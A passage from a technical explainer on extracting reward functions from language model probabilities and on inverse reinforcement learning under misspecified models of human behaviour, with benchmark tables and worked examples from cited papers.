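| Maths | 56.7% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% | 87.5% |
| Hard pairs | 49.4% | 46.6% | 56.1% |
| Reported average | 70.2% | 70.1% | 69.5% |

Matching trained reward models without any preference labels of its own is impressive, but the result depends on chat. Over the other three subjects, the endogenous reward averages 67.0% and Skywork 70.3%. (The reported averages are over levels of difficulty. Averaging over the four subjects gives the endogenous reward 71.5%.)

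In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The endogenous reward did no better than chance on these pairs, but scored 86.9% on easy pairs, where style favours the better response. Asking the same language model whether a response was good gave a lower average, 64.6%, but a higher score on hard pairs, 57.8%. Skywork's accuracy fell even more between easy and hard pairs, so trained reward models are also sensitive to style.

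The language model in this test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. That training also shaped the model's probabilities and may explain some of its success at judging chat. The result therefore does not show that every model trained by next-token prediction alone contains a good reward model. A purely pre-trained version of the same model would have been a better test.

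The endogenous reward also changes with the instructions. Li and colleagues tested four system prompts, each describing a different field, on data about what people in each field prefer. The reward matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time with the academic prompt, but only 30.4% of the time with the entertainment prompt. This makes the reward easy to adapt, but a single model can then give many different rewards, depending on the prompt the user chooses.

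### Training on maths problems

Wulfmeier and colleagues had already used inverse reinforcement learning to post-train language models from demonstrations in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues instead froze one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the reward model and trained another copy on competition problems. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%.

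It is unclear what the model learned. Each token had 5% less weight than the one before, so the first 50 tokens of a long response had 92% of the total weight, and the 300th token had a weight of about two in ten million. An answer at the end of a long solution therefore had almost no effect on the reward, which could favour correct solutions only if they tended to begin differently from incorrect ones.

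The model may have learned to stick to a suitable format. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original model starts a solution, switches to Python code, invents the code's output and gets the wrong answer. After training, it writes a short, clear solution. This is an improvement, but it doesn't require a reward that recognises correct mathematics.

Small differences in evaluation can also have large effects on this model's scores. Li and colleagues measured 63.0% for the untrained model on MATH-500, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 46.0%. Their averages for it on the five benchmarks that both papers used were 33.0% and 22.0%. This 11-point difference is nearly twice the gain from the endogenous reward.

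The gain also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on worked solutions, then trained them further using a reward extracted from the fine-tuned versions. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 30.9% to 31.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Training a Qwen model on a reward that favours wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six maths problems. The reward was the model's average log-probability per token, and for all six problems the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two other problems.

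He and colleagues chose these two problems deliberately. In an earlier experiment, sharpening had corrected both when the model trained on them directly, so general sharpening is enough to explain the result, even though the reward was wrong about the training problems. A higher benchmark score after training on an extracted reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward identifies good answers. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the reward, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

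### Length bias

Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, using 100,000 prompts with demonstrations. They then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using a reward extracted from the fine-tuned model.

Using each token's log-probability as the reward is the obvious choice, and it favours short responses. A log-probability is never positive, so every extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If each token has a probability of 80%, a 10-token response scores −2.2 and a 100-token response scores −22.3. The original model still writes long responses because there are so many of them that together they have a large share of the probability. When training removes the weight on entropy, the number of long responses no longer matters, and a short response can beat each long one.

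Li, Vu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers over the fine-tuned model's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Checkpoint subtracted | Reward only at the end | Soft values kept | No checkpoint |
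|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

Without the checkpoint, the gain disappeared for all four models, and two became clearly worse than before. The full method also beat the fine-tuned models on two other prompt sets, with win rates between 55.2% and 66.8%. On one of these sets, the advantage remained when Li, Vu and colleagues varied both models' sampling temperature, so a lower temperature alone does not explain it.

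The checkpoint may replace one length bias with another. The average log-ratio over a trained model's own text is never negative, so longer responses can now get higher rewards. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers too, and these win rates are not adjusted for length.

Subtracting the checkpoint also turns the reward into a log-ratio between two stages of imitation, which favours whatever the second half of fine-tuning made more probable. If both copies had imitated the writers perfectly, their probabilities would be the same and the reward would be zero everywhere, so the signal depends on at least one copy being imperfect. Li, Vu and colleagues found that a checkpoint from about halfway worked best, and that a later one left too little difference to learn from. Their method may therefore work by moving the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking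 it, which can be useful without revealing what the writers wanted.

The reward can still point to particular mistakes. Li, Vu and colleagues changed an overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked wage calculation, and the wrong digit received a low reward. But this is a single example that they constructed by hand.

### Why equivalent rewards train differently

Some versions in the table should be equivalent in theory. Giving the whole reward at the end of a response instead of token by token, and adding the soft values V, are both forms of potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. Yet for Mistral, moving the reward to the end lowered the win rate from 61.0% to 46.6%.

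The reason is probably noise. Li, Vu and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples responses and adjusts each token's log-probability in proportion to the reward that follows it. Adding a number to the reward that depends only on the text so far changes how much individual adjustments vary, but not their average, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one.

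Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The gradient for the better token's logit is 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 20 to both rewards leaves the average at 0.25 but raises the standard deviation to 10.25. The algorithm then needs about 1,700 times as many samples to estimate the gradient with the same precision. Real systems reduce this noise by normalising rewards, but they rarely remove it.

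The results with soft values are harder to interpret. Li, Vu and colleagues' formula for this version does not subtract the checkpoint. If they used the formula as printed, the totals would match those of the version without a checkpoint, up to a constant for each prompt, and the two versions should have had the same length bias. But the win rate for Llama was 58.8% with soft values and 49.8% without a checkpoint. They may have subtracted the checkpoint, or the soft value after the last token may not have been zero, which would change the totals.

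Li, Vu and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results with no discount, which is the case the theory covers. Their experiments therefore do not support the falling token weights that Li and colleagues used.

### Bland writing

Wang and colleagues applied the extracted reward to writing, where no simple check can establish whether a response is correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing, froze a copy as the reward model, and trained on its average log-probability per token. Other language models scored the results:

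| | Fine-tuned model | Trained on extracted reward | Trained on corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Open-ended questions | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Creative continuation | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |

The extracted reward improved most scores, but creative continuation got slightly worse. During training, the model's entropy fell and its writing became more formulaic, which Wang and colleagues call triviality bias. They prove that, without regularisation, the best policy for a single token always picks the most probable one, as in the last row of the sharpening table.

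The correction adds a second term to each token's log-probability: three times the log-ratio between the fine-tuned model and its starting point, multiplied by (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability in the fine-tuned model. For a token with a probability of 95%, (1 − p)² is 0.0025, so the correction has little effect. At 20%, it is 0.64. The corrected reward favours less predictable words that fine-tuning on good writing made more probable. It matched the judges' preferred sentences 35.8% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the plain reward. Entropy also fell more slowly during training with the corrected reward.

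When Wang and colleagues dropped the log-probability and kept only the correction, the score on long texts fell to 76.2, well below the fine-tuned model's 83.1. Li, Vu and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from a log-ratio without a separate log-probability term. They compared their model with a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning and found that earlier checkpoints gave worse results. Wang and colleagues used the model from before fine-tuning, which may partly explain the difference. Low-probability tokens probably also matter, because their log-ratios are noisy and the multiplier gives them the most weight.

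### Gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues studied what happens when training on a model's own confidence continues for longer. They computed the reward from the model as it changed, whereas Li and colleagues froze the reward model. Each update makes the model more confident, which also makes the reward sharper.

Their main example uses majority voting. The model answers a maths problem several times, and responses that agree with the most common final answer receive a reward of 1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If an answer starts at 40% and β = 1, it rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three full rounds. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is correct, if the same answer stays in the majority and every update raises its probability.

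When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 maths problems, majority voting at first did as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses affected when this happened, but nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

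The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the token probabilities led to very short answers, as expected from the length bias. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removed the advantage of short answers but led to repetition. For example, if a 20-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5 and the model adds 80 repeated tokens that average −0.01, the total falls from −10 to −10.8, but the average rises to −0.11. Performance with majority voting declined more slowly, probably because it compares final answers and doesn't directly reward predictable wording.

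To see what the model learned, He and colleagues also trained it on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, greedy decoding gave a wrong answer, but the response with the highest reward was usually correct. Huang and colleagues expect sharpening to help in this situation.

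He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems changed the model less broadly and avoided collapse, which makes the method more suitable for adapting a model to a particular test than for long general training. They also tried rewards from self-verification, in which the model checks proposed answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve. In these early tests, accuracy kept improving without collapse. Unlike sharpening, which can only make a confident mistake more likely, self-verification can make it less likely because the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check.

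## The assumptions about the expert and what happens when they fail

An observer who computes a reward from a language model's probabilities, or from the cyclist's rides, assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. This combines five assumptions, and a real person can break any of them:

| Assumption | How it might fail for the cyclist | What the observer wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward explains every choice | She wants speed on some mornings and a pleasant ride on others | A compromise that she never acts on |
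| The temperature never changes | She chooses more carelessly when tired (α = 2 instead of 1) | Time matters half as much to her when she is tired |
| The observer knows the transitions and the discount | The observer thinks the bridge is up half the time instead of a quarter | She enjoys the canal as much as saving a minute |
| Every action has a positive probability | She has never heard of the route through the park | She strongly dislikes the park |
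| Probabilities depend only on value | She treats two nearly identical routes as one option | Each of the two is worse than it really is |

A finite record can't show whether a probability is zero or just very small, so the size of the dislike inferred for the park is arbitrary. She might love the park if someone showed it to her. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic.

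### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

Skalse and Abate distinguish the behavioural model that the observer assumes from the one that the expert follows. The observer has unlimited data and picks a reward that would produce the expert's policy under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward and the true one have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a machine that will find and follow an optimal policy. They also ask whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can't reach an optimal policy.

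They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change turn one into the other: potential shaping, moving reward between possible next states without changing its average, and multiplying by a positive number. The table shows which experts an observer can misjudge and still get a reward that meets each standard:

| Observer assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
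|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann experts with another temperature |
| Soft optimality | Experts who act as if soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies | Soft-optimal experts with another temperature |

An observer who assumes that every observed action is optimal identifies the optimal policies correctly only if the expert's actions are exactly the optimal ones.

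The Boltzmann model does much better because the observer gives the most frequent action in each state the highest Q-value. If that action is the best one, the inferred optimal policy is right, whatever the exact probabilities and even if the temperature changes from state to state.

A soft-optimal observer can misidentify the best action in the same situation. In the earlier example, A leads to one final option and B to two. Suppose the option after A is worth 1 and those after B are worth 1.3 each. A Boltzmann expert at α = 1 then picks B 57% of the time. The soft-optimal observer assumes that having more options already makes the expert favour B, so it infers that B's options are each worth 0.39 less than A's. A machine that maximises this inferred reward always picks A and gets 0.3 less than it would from B.

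Boltzmann rationality is still not the safer assumption for every expert. A soft-optimal expert can take a worse action more often than a better one, as when it picked B 55% of the time although B's options were worth half as much. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would then misidentify the best action.

The last column allows a wrong temperature because the error only rescales the reward. The proof allows the size of this error to depend on the expert's reward, but the temperature has to be the same in every state.

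Skalse and Abate also explain why a smooth model has to depend on the scale of the reward. If multiplying a reward by a positive number never changed the policy, one could shrink any reward towards zero without changing behaviour. By continuity, every reward would then produce the same policy as the zero reward, and behaviour would carry no information about the reward.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

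Checking only whether two rankings match treats a tiny error the same as a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one.

The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers does not work for this. Rewards of −9 and −10 for two routes are far from −90 and −100, although both pairs favour the same route equally clearly. Rewards of 0.01 and 0 are very close to 0 and 0.01, although they favour opposite routes. Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric, which removes the irrelevant differences before comparing:

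1. From all the rewards that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between next states, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

Suppose the cyclist's routes are the path, the road and the park, and she cares only about time, so her rewards are −9, −10 and −12. An observer infers −9, −10 and −10. For a single choice, the first step subtracts the average, which gives 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67 for the true reward and 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33 for the inferred one. After the other two steps, the distance between the two rewards is 0.35. The path is the best route under both, but if it closed, an assistant using the inferred reward might send her through the park, which takes two minutes longer than the road.

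A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that the rankings are opposite. By Skalse and Abate's formula, 0.5 is the distance between any reward that prefers some policies to others and one that treats all policies as equally good. Orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Under either description, an error of 0.5 leaves little useful information.

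The metric also bounds the damage from a wrong reward. If someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance between the inferred and true rewards. The worst such loss is also at least another constant times that distance, so a large distance means that a bad replacement is possible.

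### Small errors in the discount or the transitions

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change which policies are optimal, but they presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward. They later showed that, however small the error, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least about 0.5. The result holds for all three behavioural models and for nearly any other model that is unaffected by potential shaping.

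Suppose an expert can go straight to a destination for 1 point or take a two-leg detour that earns nothing. The expert's discount factor is 0.95, but the observer assumes it is 0.94. The observer could then infer a reward of −940 for the first leg of the detour and +1,000 for the second. Discounted at 0.94, these rewards add up to zero, so they fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. At 0.95, the detour is worth −940 + 950 = 10, so a machine that maximised the inferred reward using the expert's discount factor would take the detour.

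The example depends on huge rewards that almost cancel. If the observer assumes that each leg is worth between -10 and 10 points, the same error in the discount changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate stress that their analysis is worst-case and suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, which helps only if the true reward is in the restricted set.

Wrong transitions cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot moves on a slippery floor, where a step to the right ends straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell from the robot's behaviour which reward it has. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under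 the second.

Text generation largely avoids this problem, because everyone knows that choosing a token appends it to the text. The discount factor is less certain, since nobody has established how much weight writers give to later parts of a text.

The discount may also have the wrong form. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person with k = 1 who is considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home instead.

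If someone pays for a membership and never uses it, an observer who assumes ordinary discounting may conclude that the person likes owning one. Skalse and Abate prove that even when the observer knows how such a person discounts, the person's behaviour does not generally contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy. It is also unclear which policy is right, because the person's judgement before buying conflicts with their judgement afterwards.

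### Small errors in the observed policy

An observer's estimate of the policy is always slightly off. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models guarantees that a small enough error in this estimate leads to a small error in the reward.

For the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models, experts who are almost indifferent cause the difficulty. Suppose saving a minute is worth only 0.01 points to the cyclist, so she picks the path over the road 50.25% of the time. If the observer estimates this frequency as 49.75%, the inferred reward ranks the routes in the opposite order, and the distance is 1. This error is of little concern, because an observer can see that such an expert has no clear preference.

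Ruling out small rewards does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without strengthening the preferences behind it. The observer would instead have to set a minimum size for what remains of the reward after the first step of the STARC calculation.

Very strong preferences also cause problems, because they make some actions so rare that the rewards inferred for them are unreliable. If the strength of the preferences has both a lower and an upper limit, sufficiently small errors in a soft-optimal policy lead to small errors in the reward, but how small the policy errors must be depends on those limits.

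### Ordinary human errors

Worst cases may be rare in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the assumed model of a person, measured by KL divergence, with the squared error in the reward's parameters.

Suppose the actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This human differs from the model only at the exact angles in the record. Single angles have almost no probability, so the difference barely affects the KL divergence, but the observer fits the reward to those angles alone.

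Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the observer's records so exactly. Hong and colleagues therefore also assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, so a better model of people gives a tighter bound on that error.

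The guarantee can still be weak. For a choice between two routes, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. If the observer allows differences of up to 5 points, p can reach 99.3%, so the smallest curvature, c, is only 0.0066. A KL divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of 1.7 points. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by the ordinary distance between parameters. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

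Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people with false beliefs about how the world works or too little concern for the future. Small errors in the assumed model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward when the theory's conditions were likely to hold. They found the same with a bias derived from real human demonstrations.

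*Human irrationality* (2021) tested larger errors, again with simulated people. When the observer knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer. When the observer instead assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, inference got worse by much more than it varied from one bias to another.

In one example, a person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing another one further away. An observer who assumes that the person saw both concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger. More such data would make the observer more confident, because the person makes the same mistake every time. An entropy bonus doesn't account for consistent mistakes like this one, only for random ones.

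### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the obvious remedy, inferring the person's biases along with the reward, can never work from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Soft optimality at a given temperature is one planner, and others can include any bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

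Any reward is then possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The observer also cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously, because whatever policy it follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The argument goes as follows:

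1. Anyone with a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a useless explanation, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or a person who wants nothing except to take exactly the actions they take.
3. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest possible.
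4. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of extra detail, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, so it is probably more complex.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. The cyclist may want to get to work as quickly as possible and usually succeed, or she may want the slowest route and plan so badly that she usually takes the fastest. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. Observing her on different roads would not help, because both explanations predict the same choices on every map. The earlier results on observing an expert in several environments avoid this problem because they assume the planner is known.

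One can question the last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. But these objections don't show how to find that explanation, and the cyclist's two minus signs remain a problem in any reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that observers need normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. If the cyclist says that she took the wrong turn, most people treat that as evidence of a mistake, so they must be assuming that what she says is better evidence of what she wanted than the turn she took.

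Another response is to learn the planner from data with the help of added assumptions. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, assuming, for example, that people are close to noisily rational. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the developers' training objective is independent evidence about the planner, but nobody has a comparable record for the people who wrote the training text.

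### Similar options and multiple wordings

The assumption that probabilities depend only on value fails when some options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 77 people who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw two equally long routes, one on each side, and chose the left one 47.5% of the time. The other group saw the same routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

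Bobu and colleagues compared these choices with the standard model, which is the soft-optimal model for whole routes when the map has no chance events. With three routes on the right, the model predicts that 23% of people will go left, but 41% did.

Ziebart and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their model gives equally good routes equal probabilities, even when the routes overlap. The people in this experiment behaved more as if they first picked a side. Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are. LESS predicts 47.5%, and the result was statistically consistent with that prediction but not with the standard model's. The second group had only 37 people, so the experiment does not settle how strongly people group similar options. In simulations, LESS also inferred rewards more accurately.

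Text has far more near-duplicates than a map, and the earlier example of the bare "Yes" showed how they distort the endogenous reward. If authors choose between two meanings equally often, but one has a single wording and the other has four equally common ones, each of those four wordings scores log 4 ≈ 1.39 points lower than the single wording at α = 1, although the authors don't consider it any worse.

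Summing the probabilities of all the wordings fixes the example, but someone has to decide which texts mean the same thing. "No" and "I'm afraid not" give the same answer, but a customer might strongly prefer one of them. Similarly, LESS requires the user to choose the features for comparing options. If those features leave out politeness, the observer treats the two replies as duplicates and cannot learn that people prefer the polite one.

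### Many authors in one corpus

A large collection of text has millions of authors, and a single reward may not describe them even if each is perfectly soft-optimal. Suppose two equally large groups choose among three ways of ending a story, with α = 1:

| | Ending A | Ending B | Ending C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for the second group | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
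| Share of all stories | 37% | 37% | 26% |

If the two groups' points are comparable, C is the best compromise. But it is the least common ending, so an observer who assumes a single author gives it the lowest reward, 0.36 points below the others. More text would not correct this error, because it comes from the exponential in the softmax, which gives each group's favourite a large share.

The reward also gives more weight to authors who write more. If the first group wrote nine times as many stories as the second, A would appear 1.8 points better than B, even though the groups are the same size.

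A language model can often infer the kind of author from the earlier text, and its next-token probabilities shift towards that group's habits. The extracted reward then changes with the apparent author. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' reward matched academics' preferences well with one system prompt and badly with another.

Frequency also reflects what people write about. After "She was born in", a model may give "London" a much higher probability than "Ouagadougou" because English texts mention more people from London. This difference can arise without anyone thinking that London is a better birthplace or a better word.

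### Testing whether a particular goal explains behaviour

As shown earlier, some reward fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. To claim that a reward is what people value, an observer has to name the goal in advance and check how well it predicts what they do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the soft-optimal policy for this. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

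1. Choose a goal and write it as a reward.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for that reward at every temperature.
3. Find the temperature at which it best predicts the agent's actions, measured by average log-probability.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform random guess would get.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin-toss prediction averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

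Because the method searches over temperatures, doubling the reward does not change the score. If the agent's actions cannot affect the goal, the score is zero. The search also includes negative temperatures, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. This distinguishes the two mice, but Armstrong and Mindermann could still object that the mouse running away wants the cheese and plans terribly.

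MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The score fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

They then used a neural network to search for the reward over grid positions that best predicted the agent's behaviour. That score stayed high even when the goal area was large. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its route better than its training reward did.

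The choice of what to measure matters even more for text. If the reward can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, because one can always reward it for doing what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. The goal has to depend on something other than the wording, such as whether an answer is true.

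*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to the measure on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The scores do depend on which goals and variables the observer considers. But once the observer has fixed these, the score still reflects how well a stated goal predicts behaviour, and it can be low.

Suppose a language model names the capital of Australia from four options, and picks Canberra 70% of the time, Sydney 28%, and Melbourne and Perth 1% each. If the goal is to be right, all three wrong answers are equally bad, so the best soft-optimal prediction is 70% for Canberra and 10% for each of the others. This scores 0.45. A reward that can depend on the exact answer reproduces all four probabilities and scores 0.69. It would score the same for any model with these four percentages in a different order.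 The score for being right could have been close to zero, so the 0.45 is evidence for that goal. The remaining 0.24 comes from the model's preference for Sydney over the other wrong answers, which the goal of being right does not explain.

Even a high score would leave other goals possible, because a model that repeats whatever most texts say would also usually pick Canberra. One could separate the two goals by asking questions whose most common answer in the training text is false. True answers to those questions would be evidence that the model aims to be right rather than to repeat common claims.
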